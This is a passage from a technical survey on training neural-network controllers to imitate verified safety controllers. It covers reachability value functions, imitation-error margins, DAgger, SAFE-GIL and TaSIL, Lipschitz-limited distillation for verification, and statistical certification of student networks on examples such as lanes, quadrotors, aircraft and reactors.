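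An option that takes less computation is to keep the original value function and start only from states where V is at least c. If each unit of imitation error changes V's rate of change by at most d, an error of at most ε can lower V by at most dεT over a horizon T. The student therefore stays safe for that time if c > dεT. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and a horizon of ten seconds, c must exceed 0.1. These losses add up over time because the optimal action is guaranteed only to keep V from falling. A barrier inequality requires h to increase once it has fallen below zero, which limits its overshoot to dε/α.

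### Jumps that a smooth network cannot copy

Both calculations need a bound on the imitation error in every state, and a switching teacher makes a small bound impossible. Suppose the teacher's output jumps from −0.2 to 0.2 at a switching surface. A continuous network has a single output there, so it differs from the teacher by at least 0.2 on at least one side. Training can narrow the band of states with large errors, but it can't reduce the largest error below half the jump.

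The harm this does depends on the shape of V. If V is smooth, the coefficient that decides the action passes through zero at the switching surface, so every action there has nearly the same effect on V. The lane's switching surface is at the centre, where weak steering is harmless. In discrete time, weak steering is better than full steering, which could leave the vehicle at 0.3 after one step instead of 0.1.

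But V can also have a kink, for example where a car is heading straight for an obstacle. Steering fully left and steering fully right may both avoid the obstacle, while the average of the two hits it. A network trained by least squares on a mixture of both labels learns something close to that average.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trains a student on switching actions. For each actuator, the method simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, and the label is the limit that leads to the state with the better value. If the two values are nearly equal, the label is ambiguous and gets little weight in training.

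In a simulation of two cars passing through a bottleneck, this student succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs. Students trained by policy gradients, which adjust the network directly to improve simulated outcomes, succeeded in between 81 and 92 per cent. These are measured success rates, and the student's labels come from a learned value function, so there is no verified teacher whose proof could extend to the student. Feng and colleagues also note that their method does not converge to the exact optimum in discrete time, because it considers only extreme actions.

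### Learning the switches as yes-or-no decisions

Since each actuator has only two useful settings, a network can learn which one to choose instead of imitating the teacher's numerical control value. In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018) train one small binary classifier per actuator and time step, working backward from the end of the horizon. To label a sampled state, they try each setting for one step, use the classifiers already trained to control the rest of the run, and choose the setting with the better outcome as the label. A classifier's output can jump, so the half-jump error disappears, but the classifier may still put the switching surface in the wrong place.

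Their guarantee holds regardless of how accurately the classifiers match the optimal controller. To judge a state, they simulate the learned controller from that state and record whether it succeeds. No controller can do better than the optimal one, so any state from which the learned controller succeeds belongs to the true safe set. Mistakes by the classifiers only make the computed set smaller. This argument covers every state from which they run the simulation, including states not in the training data.

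Simulating the learned controller can prove worst-case safety only if the plant has no disturbance or the worst disturbance is known in advance. If a network has to learn the disturbance too, it may learn one that is too mild, and the simulation then won't cover the worst case. Rubies-Royo and colleagues found that for a quadrotor model with six state variables, a learned disturbance gave nearly correct sets, but they were no longer conservative.

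For a vehicle model with four state variables, their method took 30 minutes, while a grid method took three days. With two variables, their method was slower, taking 10 minutes against the grid method's 20 seconds. It took about an hour for a quadrotor model with seven coupled variables, which was too large for grid methods. They flew a small quadrotor with the resulting controller, and it stayed well within the computed tracking error. They had trained the controller against a learned disturbance, so the flight is a test result without a formal guarantee.

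Rubies-Royo and colleagues also mention that the extreme action is necessary only at the boundary of the set. A designer who wants a teacher that is easier to copy can therefore use a smooth controller inside it and switch to full correction only when V gets low.

### Approximating the value function instead

A network can also learn V itself. The on-board computer then lets an ordinary controller act while V is positive and otherwise takes the avoiding action given by the gradient of V. Safety now depends on the errors in V and its gradient rather than on a bound on the imitation error. If the network overestimates V, it can classify unsafe states as safe. If the gradient is wrong, it can choose the wrong action, even when V is accurate. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(200x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 2, which is enough to reverse a gradient of 1 and therefore the action.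 Feng and colleagues observed similar ripples in a network built from sine functions.

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach trains such a network without examples of correct values. It samples states and times and penalises the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that a network's values converge uniformly to the true ones if its largest residual over all states and times and its error at the end of the horizon both go to zero. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an engineer cannot use it to bound the error of a network with a residual of 0.01. It assumes that the equation has a differentiable solution, which rules out kinks, and it covers the values but not their gradients. The original DeepReach minimises an average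 residual, not the largest one. Hofgard retrained existing networks on the largest residual among sampled points, and the maximum error in V fell noticeably within about five minutes of training.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) verifies a finished network without showing that it is close to the true V. For a fixed controller, the method checks that every state the network classifies as safe satisfies the safety constraints and is followed by another state classified as safe. Together these conditions make the set of such states invariant. Because the networks are piecewise linear, a mixed-integer solver can search the whole state space for a counterexample. If it finds one, training continues with that state added to the data. The proof is complete once the solver shows that no counterexample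 exists.

The method succeeded on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The final check took between half a second and about five minutes, and the verified sets contained between 40 and 96 per cent of the states from which the controller was actually safe. However, the model includes no disturbance, and in seven of the nine tasks Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics or constraints with neural approximations. The proof covers the approximations and does not bound how far they differ from the original equations. It also applies to only one controller, so replacing that controller with a student requires a new check.

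Training can also fail to remove the last counterexamples, or it can shrink the safe set to nothing. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to sparse counterexamples, which correct the network only locally, and proposes a more systematic search of the state space.

### Training the network to err on the safe side

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only positive ones are dangerous. They can push the network's value above the true value and hide unsafe states, while negative residuals make the network more conservative. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the residual towards −m, where m is a chosen safety margin. Its output formula also keeps the network's value from exceeding the current clearance g.

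They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never lies above the true V, and lies at most mT below it over a horizon T. Its unsafe set therefore contains the whole tube. A trained network only approximates this solution, so the theorem does not apply to it. A second result does apply to trained networks. If the residual is at most δ everywhere, then treating every state with a value up to δT as unsafe covers the tube. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points, which supports the bound on only 99 per cent of the sampled region, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

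They give measured error rates for the networks themselves. In the aircraft tests below, one aircraft avoids another that tries to collide with it. The model describes the pair with either three relative or six absolute state variables.

| Test | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, three variables | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Unsafe states classified as safe, six variables | 1.23% | 0.06% |
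| Collisions from safe starts, three variables, direct pursuit | 4.6% | 0% |
| Collisions from safe starts, six variables, learned adversary | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Collisions of a 13-variable quadrotor, starts not known to be safe | 8.1% | 5.2% |

With six variables, ConDR missed 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states, yet the aircraft collided in 7.8 per cent of runs that began in safe states. The classification rate averages over the state space, while an adversary drives the aircraft towards the boundary, where mistakes matter most. The rate also does not measure whether the avoiding action is right. Givens and colleagues trained one variant without the term that stops the network from classifying everything as unsafe. This variant missed no unsafe states, but the aircraft collided in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent without a filter.

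The margin m also protects against errors in the plant model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, and collision rates stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about m. By the same argument, the margin protects against an imitation error that changes the rate of V by less than m, provided the residual is at most −m everywhere.

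*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) derives certified inner and outer approximations of the reachable set from verified, rather than sampled, bounds on the residual. The method applies to plants with both random and adversarial disturbances. Gim, Yang and Kim carried out the complete certification, including rounding errors, for a game with one state variable. For their aircraft and quadrotor examples, which have three to ten state variables, they trained candidate networks and tested them in simulation.

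## Collecting demonstrations and training the network

To train a student that stays within the teacher's error margin, the developer has to decide which states to include in the training data, how to label them, which loss to minimise and how steeply the network's output may change with the state.

The simplest method is to query the teacher at states sampled from across the whole safe set. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Alsmeier and colleagues already needed millions of samples for four variables. For larger systems, developers often record complete runs of the teacher instead, which concentrates the data in the states the plant normally visits.

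### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Recorded runs contain only the states the teacher visits. Suppose teacher B, with its weak correction u = −0.3x, drives in calm air from starting points within 0.1 of the lane centre. It always steers inwards, so every recorded state lies within 0.1 of the centre. A student trained on these runs steers 0.012 too far to the right throughout that range. Beyond x = 0.1 it has no training data, and its output stays at −0.018.

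From x = 0.1, this student moves the vehicle to 0.102 and then to 0.1044. The vehicle's distance from 0.09 grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, and after 25 steps it is out of the lane, even without wind. The student's error was at most 0.012 on the recorded states, but it is 0.28 at the edge of the lane.

Researchers call the change in visited states "distribution shift" and the resulting growth in error "compounding error". How serious the problem is depends on the teacher. A student of teacher A with the same error of 0.012 settles 0.017 from the centre, well within the recorded range, because teacher A's strong correction removes most of each deviation before the next one occurs.

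### Asking the teacher about the student's states

One remedy is to let the student drive and ask the teacher what it would have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They tested it on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop:

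1. Drive with a mixture of teacher and student, β_t·π_T + (1 − β_t)·π_θ.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action.
3. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and retrain the student on everything.

The teacher's share β_t falls from round to round. In the racing study by Cao and Borrelli it was 0.99ᵗ, so the teacher's share was still 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 300. In the lane example, the new data would include 0.102, 0.1044 and the states after them, each with an inward correction. Retraining on this data would remove the level stretch.

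*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that any "no-regret" learning rule can replace retraining on all the data. The average loss of such a rule over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The formal guarantee therefore concerns average error and cannot show that a student stays within an error margin.

DAgger also requires a partly trained student to control the system, which is harmless in simulation but may be harmful on a real machine. If the teacher is a predictive controller, a run must stop once the student reaches a state with no feasible plan, because the teacher has no action to provide as a label.

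### Steering demonstrations towards danger

Another remedy is to disturb the teacher's actions while it controls the system, so that the recorded runs include recoveries. DART, an established method, adds random noise. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to choose the disturbance.

One method models the student's future error as a disturbance d added to the action, with |d| ≤ d̄, and computes the value function for the game between the controller and this disturbance. At each step of a demonstration, it draws d̄ at random between zero and a chosen maximum. It then applies the teacher's action plus the disturbance that lowers the value function fastest, which pushes the plant towards the unsafe states. It stores the teacher's action without the disturbance as the label, so the student learns the correction.

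In their first test, a wheeled robot with three state variables had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The teacher was a predictive controller. Computing the value function on a grid of 101 points per axis took about 17 seconds. The second test was an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator, where the teacher knew the exact position and the student saw only camera images. Larger disturbances made both students safer, at some cost in performance:

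| Task | Largest disturbance | Failures | Cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.1 | 66% | 9.5 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.3 | 63% | 12.6 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.5 | 11% | 14.1 |

The robot's disturbances are in radians per second, and both vehicles had a steering limit of 1. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not make the students safer in either task, so the direction of the disturbance mattered. Combining SAFE-GIL with DAgger on the wheeled robot gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and better performance than SAFE-GIL alone.

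Ciftci and colleagues also trained a small quadrotor on five demonstrations by a human pilot. They flew each student five times through each of four obstacle layouts, two of them new. The student trained by plain cloning crashed in 11 of its 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL student never crashed. If the crash rate were the same in all four layouts, 20 flights without a crash would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

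The method needs a plant model, although a simplified one was enough for the quadrotor. The teacher must also be able to recover from the disturbances, and Ciftci and colleagues warn that it may not recover from those above a certain size. None of their teachers had a safety proof. If the teacher is verified, its proof already covers injected errors within the error margin, so demonstrations with errors up to that limit stay safe. If a developer injects up to 0.05 into teacher A's actions, on top of wind of up to 0.1, the demonstrations can reach 0.21 from the centre instead of 0.14. A student with an error of at most 0.05 could also reach 0.21, but no further.

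### Exponential growth in stable systems

The lane is unstable without control, so it may seem unsurprising that errors grow there. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can also grow exponentially in a stable plant with a stabilising teacher. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The plant is stable both on its own and under the teacher. If two runs start from different states and receive different inputs, the gap between them satisfies ‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖ with ρ < 1, so the effect of every difference fades exponentially.
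- The plant and the teacher are smooth and deterministic.
- The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot query the teacher or try anything out on the plant.
- The student's action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state.

Under these conditions there is a family of problems in which a learner can reduce the expected error on the teacher's own states to the order of εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as n grows. Yet for any learning algorithm, at least one problem in the family makes the student's expected cost in operation exceed the teacher's by at least

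C₂·min{1.05ᴴ·εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

Here L and M limit how steep and how curved the student may be, and C₂ is a constant. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, but the second term eventually caps the growth. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the rewards recorded with them.

The proof centers on two plants, each with two state variables. The demonstrations run along the second axis, where the two plants and their teachers are identical. A small error by the student moves the state in the direction of the first axis, where the demonstrations contain no corrections. Let a be the student's gain in that direction. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 + μ + a in one plant and by a − 1 + μ/4 in the other, where μ is a fixed number of at most one half. These factors differ by 2 +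 3μ/4, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The deviation therefore grows in at least one of the plants for any value of a.

Applying no control would be safe in both plants, since both are stable without it, but the student would then not match the demonstrations. A coupling between the two variables keeps the first plant stable, and the teachers' action along the second axis cancels that coupling.

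Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a problem of this kind. The error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while the cost in operation rose, and random actions did better than every trained policy. They also prove a stronger result for plants that are unstable without control, where the factor becomes 2ᴴ, about a million after 20 steps, for every kind of student. This result requires enough state variables relative to the horizon, so it does not apply to the one-dimensional lane.

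### Why an error margin still works

These theorems are consistent with the argument that a student within the error margin is safe. If the student's error is at most ε in every state it reaches, the stability condition keeps its run within Cε/(1 − ρ) of the teacher's run over any horizon. The theorems assume only a small average error on the teacher's states. In other states, the error can grow as the student deviates from the teacher, as in the lane example, where it rose from 0.012 to 0.28.

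Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this problem. The most relevant one requires a model of the plant, which a developer who copies a verified controller normally has because the proof needed one. The developer can then consider only students that keep the plant stable. For these students, the extra cost in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the average error summed over the run. Finding such a student may take a great deal of computation.

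Spread-out data also help. The theorem's bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon if the states the teacher visits at each step have a sufficiently smooth and broad probability density. Adding Gaussian noise to the demonstrations can produce such a density if the actions can move the plant in every direction. This supports disturbing the demonstrations, although random noise alone did not help in the SAFE-GIL tests.

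The remaining workarounds use more complicated students. With action chunking, the student commits to several actions at a time before measuring the state again. A diffusion policy generates its action by a random process that depends on the state. Both did better than plain cloning in the simulations. But the margin argument compares one student action with one teacher action in each state, so an action-chunking student, which acts on old measurements, needs a different proof.

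Discrete actions are easier to copy than continuous ones because a student can match the teacher's action exactly. If it does so most of the time, its error grows at most polynomially. Exact matches are unrealistic with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a function to within 1/n from n samples and still be expected to miss the exact value at every other point. This difference favours the yes-or-no classifiers that Rubies-Royo and colleagues trained for switching controllers.

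### Matching the teacher's slope

In the two-plant construction, the demonstrations did not reveal how the teacher's action changes away from the recorded path. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add this information to the loss. TaSIL, short for Taylor series imitation learning, penalises differences between the derivatives of the two policies as well as between their actions:

Σⱼ maxₖ ‖∂ʲ(π_θ − π_T)(xₖ)‖, for j = 0, …, p,

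where the xₖ are the states on a teacher's run. The term with j = 0 compares actions, and the term with j = 1 compares slopes. In the lane, a smooth student that matches teacher B's slope of −0.3 at x = 0.1 keeps correcting for at least a short distance beyond the data, where the earlier student went flat. In the two-plant construction, the slopes would reveal which teacher the student is copying.

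Pfrommer and colleagues prove that if disturbances fade under the teacher, a small TaSIL loss on the teacher's runs guarantees a small imitation error on the student's own runs. The number of derivatives the loss must include depends on how robust the teacher is. On simulated robots, adding the derivative terms improved plain cloning, DART and DAgger. But the method needs the teacher's derivatives, which are of little use when the teacher is a switching controller, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches.

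In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) extend TaSIL to a plant that differs from the one in the demonstrations. They compare student and teacher under the worst probability distribution of states within a chosen distance of each recorded state. They have no teacher actions at these nearby states, so they estimate those actions from the teacher's recorded action and slope. They also add a penalty when the next state might break a limit. During operation, an adaptive controller counteracts part of the disturbance.

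In Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's simulation, a drone had to fly a circle of radius 0.8 inside limits also set at 0.8, so exact imitation left no room for error. The student trained with standard TaSIL crossed the limits with and without disturbances, and also with the adaptive controller. The student trained with the new loss left the circle near the limits and stayed inside them. They plot these runs but give no violation rates. They chose the size of the uncertainty empirically, so the experiment does not certify the student.

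### Penalising unsafe actions

Training with a penalty for unsafe actions trades that penalty off against the imitation loss. In the lane at x = 1, the safe actions are those between −2.1 and −0.3. Suppose the demonstrator chose −0.2, which is too weak, and the developer adds a penalty of weight λ on the squared distance to the safe range. Training then converges to −0.29 with λ = 9 and to −0.299 with λ = 99, both still outside the safe range. The penalty's gradient is zero at −0.3, while the imitation loss still pushes the action towards −0.2. Cao and Borrelli prove that no finite weight removes this bias when the imitation loss pushes the action past the limit. Large weights also force smaller training steps.

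Their alternative, interleaved projected gradient descent, trains for imitation and safety in separate steps. After each imitation step, the method takes several safety steps, each of which finds the safe action nearest to the network's current output and trains the network towards it. The number of safety steps per imitation step grows with the logarithm of the training time and reached eight in the racing study.

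Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions approach the safe ranges in the training states, provided that every safety step moves them consistently in that direction. Their theorem does not extend to other states. They compared the methods on the simulated racing car, using DAgger to collect the data:

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
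| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty with its best weight, 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty with weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Interleaved steps with weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Interleaving removed most, but not all, of the violations without slowing the car. Four of the six training runs with interleaving produced students with no violations in 120 test episodes, and the other two students had five and two violations. Recomputing the nearest safe action before every safety step was important. When Cao and Borrelli computed it only once per block, the violation rate was 6.1 per cent.

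The theorem does not explain this success, because the race did not meet its conditions. The safety filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used for safety steps. When a block of safety steps changed the network's outputs, 88 to 95 per cent of that change was on states that needed no correction.

The improvement came from the training data. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain cloning on the final data sets from several training runs. Training on data from an interleaved run led to violations in 3.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 30.6 per cent for data from a plain run. The safety steps had changed how the student drove during collection, and therefore which states the expert labelled. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a safety filter as a fallback during operation.

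### Making the network easier to verify

A student network can imitate the controller well and still be too steep for a verification tool to prove safe. Such tools enclose the reachable set in a simpler, larger shape, and a steep network, whose output changes sharply with its input, can make that shape grow until it overlaps the unsafe states. The tool then returns "unknown", even if every real run is safe.

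Fan, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, ran into this problem with a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle and reach a target in 40 steps. They computed an optimal controller on a grid and trained a network on 1.3 million of its actions. Every simulated run succeeded, but the network's Lipschitz constant was 244.3. After 13 hours, the verification tool ReachNN returned "unknown" because its enclosure of the reachable states touched the forbidden region at step 15.

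They then trained a second network to imitate the first, a process known as distillation, while also lowering the second network's Lipschitz constant. At each training step, they compared the direction that reduced the imitation error with the one that reduced the Lipschitz constant. If the two broadly agreed, the update followed the direction halfway between them. If they conflicted, the update followed one of them, with the part that opposed the other removed. Imitation had priority until its error fell below a chosen tolerance.

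| Lipschitz constant | ReachNN's result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (first network) | Unknown, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| 100.0 | Unknown, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| 13.1 | Proved safe and on target for all 40 steps | 78 minutes |

ReachNN replaces the network with a polynomial and checks the difference between the two on a grid of points. To allow for error between the points, it adds the Lipschitz constant times a measure of the grid spacing. If the constant is 18.6 times smaller, the grid can be 18.6 times coarser along each axis for the same allowance, which means roughly 6,500 times fewer points with three state variables.

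The benefit depends on the verification tool. For similar networks with a different activation function, reducing the constant from 348.6 to 17.1 let Verisig continue to step 18 instead of step 6, but Verisig never completed a proof. The smoother student also turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle.

Requiring the student to be smooth can use up part of the error margin. Teacher A has a slope of 0.9. If the developer limits the student's slope to 0.5, its closest match to the teacher is u = −0.5x, which has an error of 0.4 at the edge of the lane. That is within the margin of 0.6, and the vehicle stays within 0.8 of the centre after one step. With a limit of 0.2, the error would be 0.7, which exceeds the margin, and the vehicle could reach 1.1.

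*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) first combines several controllers into one teacher, using reinforcement learning to set each controller's weight according to the state. When training the student to imitate this teacher, it shifts the input state at some randomly chosen steps in the direction that most increases the imitation error, but keeps the original label. This makes the student smoother, because it learns to give similar actions in neighbouring states. A penalty on large network weights lowers the Lipschitz constant further.

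Compared with direct distillation from the same teacher, this reduced the constant from 20.5 to 7.6 for an oscillator, from 12.1 to 7.1 for a system with three state variables, and from 126.1 to 72.5 for a pole balanced on a cart. Computing an invariant set for the oscillator took 32 minutes instead of about 11 hours. For the three-variable system, verification of the directly distilled student crashed after 12 steps, while the smoother student passed a 15-step check within minutes.

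Wang, Huang and colleagues started from unverified controllers. Individually, these kept the plant safe from only 79 to 91 per cent of the sampled starting states, so there was no guarantee to transfer, and they verified the student networks directly. Their proofs assume exact state measurements. With measurement errors, the verification tools could not give useful bounds in reasonable time, so they tested robustness to such errors only in simulations from 500 starting states.

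### Safe teachers are harder to copy across tasks

A student often receives a task, such as the position a drone should fly to, as well as a state, so the developer must also choose a sample of tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, tested how well students copy their teachers on tasks missing from the training data.

The networks learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different targets by imitating three teachers. The first ignored safety, the second avoided a fixed set of forbidden cubes, and the third was designed to perform well under the worst force within a given bound. The errors below measure how far the student's actions were from the teacher's, not how often the quadcopter crashed.

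| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Withstands the worst force | 0.71 | 194.16 |

All three students matched their teachers closely on the training targets. On new targets, the two students with safe teachers had errors about six and eight times as large as the error of the student whose teacher ignored safety. The gap was smaller for a language model trained to operate customer-management software. Its error on new tasks was 25.94 with a safe teacher and 16.93 with an unsafe one.

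Slutzky and colleagues attribute the difference to the steepness of the function being learned. A small change of target may leave an ordinary route almost unchanged but send a safe route around the other side of an obstacle. For linear plants with quadratic costs, they compare the maps from task to controller with and without protection against disturbances, and prove a lower bound on the ratio of the protected map's Lipschitz constant to the unprotected map's. The bound can be arbitrarily large, but when it falls below one it does not show that the safe map is steeper. In their numerical tests, the safe map was always steeper. The theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden regions, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the error on new tasks.

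The error also has to stay within the margin across tasks, because the task is now another input to the network. A quadcopter student network with an error below one on every training target could still far exceed the margin on the next target an operator enters.

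## Bounding the difference between network and teacher

After training, developers have to show that the student stays within the error margin ε in every state the plant may reach. Yu and colleagues point out that a largest error must exist, because student and teacher both produce bounded actions on a bounded set of states. Their argument doesn't give a value for this error that can be compared with ε. To get one, developers can test random runs, combine dense training data with limits on how steep both controllers are, or use an optimiser to search for the worst state.

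### Testing random runs

Hertneck and colleagues test the student on whole runs. They draw a random starting state from the teacher's feasible set and let the student control the simulated plant until it reaches the terminal set, where the terminal law takes over. At every state along the way, they also solve the teacher's optimisation problem. The run passes if the student's and teacher's actions never differ by more than ε, which was 0.0051 for their reactor.

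If the starting states are independent, so are the results, and each run passes with the same unknown probability μ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of passes μ̂ in p runs can stray from μ:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ g) ≤ 2·exp(−2pg²).

Once the developer chooses a confidence level, the formula gives the gap g, and the developer can claim with that confidence that μ is at least μ̂ − g.

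For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues wanted a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed and about 45 failed. With that many runs, the lower confidence limit is 0.0087 below the observed rate, which puts it just above 99 per cent. The teacher took 0.71 seconds per action and the student 3 milliseconds. At the teacher's speed, labelling the 1.6 million training states one after another would take about 315 hours, and validation needs another teacher solution for every step of every run.

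Hoeffding's inequality requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. A student with a true success rate below 99 per cent passes n runs in a row with probability less than 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 1 per cent at n = 459, so 459 runs without a failure are enough to show a success rate of at least 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality with a gap of 0.01 also allows no failures but requires about 23,000 runs, and the two-sided form above requires 26,492.

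| Success rate to show, with 99% confidence | Runs by exact count, no failures | Runs by one-sided Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 459 | 23,026 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 99.99% | 46,050 | 230 million |

The exact count can also allow for failures. With one failure, the first claim needs 662 runs instead of 459. For the reactor, 45 failures in 34,980 runs support a success rate of at least 99.8 per cent.

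These confidence levels assume that the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and tests only one student. Hertneck and colleagues add runs and repeat the check until it succeeds or reaches a limit, which gives a bad student several chances to pass. They also train again if validation fails. A developer who tests 20 inadequate students in turn, each with a 1 per cent chance of passing, has an 18 per cent chance of accepting one. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative enough that it probably makes up for the repeated checks in the reactor study, but a developer who uses the exact count doesn't have that margin.

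### Why passing in most states is not enough

Sampling single states takes less computation than sampling runs, but it supports a much weaker claim. If the student stays within the margin with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it does so for 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real steps are not independent, so the 100 failure probabilities of 0.01 could add up to 1, and the per-step result guarantees nothing about the run. To show that the student stays within the margin for a whole run with probability 99 per cent, a developer needs 99.99 per cent per step, which requires 46,050 samples without a violation.

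Those samples must also come from the states the plant visits. Suppose a student copies teacher A exactly in 99.5 per cent of the safe set, everywhere except within 0.005 of the lane centre, where its error exceeds the margin. In calm air, each step shrinks the vehicle's offset to 0.3 of its previous value, so every run enters this band and exceeds the margin within five steps, even if it starts at the edge of the safe set.

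Testing whole runs avoids this problem, but only for the conditions tested. The reactor runs had random starting states and no disturbance apart from the student's own error. A disturbance such as wind could push a plant into states that such runs never reach. The developer can add random wind to the simulation, but the result covers only that distribution of wind, whereas the teacher's proof covers every disturbance within its bound. Even if a 99 per cent claim holds, a controller that starts 100 times a day could leave its margin once a day.

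### Dense data and limited slopes

Alsmeier and colleagues derive a bound for every state from the training data. Let x be any state and x* a training state at distance r from it. Three quantities limit the error at x:

- The teacher's action changes by at most L_T·r between x and x*, where L_T is the teacher's Lipschitz constant.
- The student's action changes by at most L_S·r, where L_S is the student's Lipschitz constant.
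- At x* itself, the two actions differ by at most ε_D, the largest error on the training data.

The error at x is therefore at most ε_D + (L_T + L_S)·r. It stays within ε if

r ≤ (ε − ε_D)/(L_T + L_S).

So the developer needs a training state within this radius of every state in the set.

For teacher A, L_T is 0.9. If the student's constant is 1.1, the training error is 0.1 and the permitted error is 0.15, the radius is 0.05/2 = 0.025. Each training state then covers an interval of length 0.05, so covering the safe set from −1 to 1 takes 40 training states. Six state variables with the same range and constants require 40⁶, or about 4 billion, if distance means the largest difference in any one variable. With Euclidean distance, a square grid requires over 200 times as many.

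A larger margin greatly reduces the number of training states needed. If the developer uses teacher A's whole margin of 0.6, the radius grows to 0.25, so four training states cover the lane and 4,096 cover the six-variable set.

The bound also explains how a student could match teacher A at 21 evenly spaced states and still steer the wrong way at x = 0.95. The student's output changed by 1 between x = 0.95, where it was +0.1, and x = 1, where it was correct, so its Lipschitz constant was at least 20. With a constant of 20, the formula allows an error of 1.045 at x = 0.95, so a developer who knew the constant would have known that 21 states were too few.

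### The reactor certificate

For their reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and aimed for a training error of at most 0.01. They estimated the teacher's constant at 3.15 and limited the student's to 3.5. The radius was therefore 0.04/6.65 = 0.0060, and covering the feasible set took 6,417,883 training states. At the teacher's average solving time, computing its outputs for all of these states takes about 37 hours.

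They enforced the student's limit during training. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices by the Lipschitz constants of its activation functions gives an upper bound on how steep the network is. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, they scaled all the weight matrices down by the same factor. The finished network, with three hidden layers of 32 units, had a bound of 3.4999 and a largest training error of 0.0014.

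In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps, the error never came near 0.05. Even if every starting state had been random, these runs would support only a success rate of at least 95.5 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. Any stronger claim depends on the coverage argument and its assumptions.

The least certain number is the teacher's Lipschitz constant. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it by slightly changing the state at 10,000 points and taking the largest slope they found, so the true maximum may be higher. The certificate can tolerate a somewhat higher constant because the training error, 0.0014, was lower than planned. With the same data, the difference between network and teacher stays below 0.05 even if the teacher's constant is as high as 4.59, about 45 per cent above the estimate.

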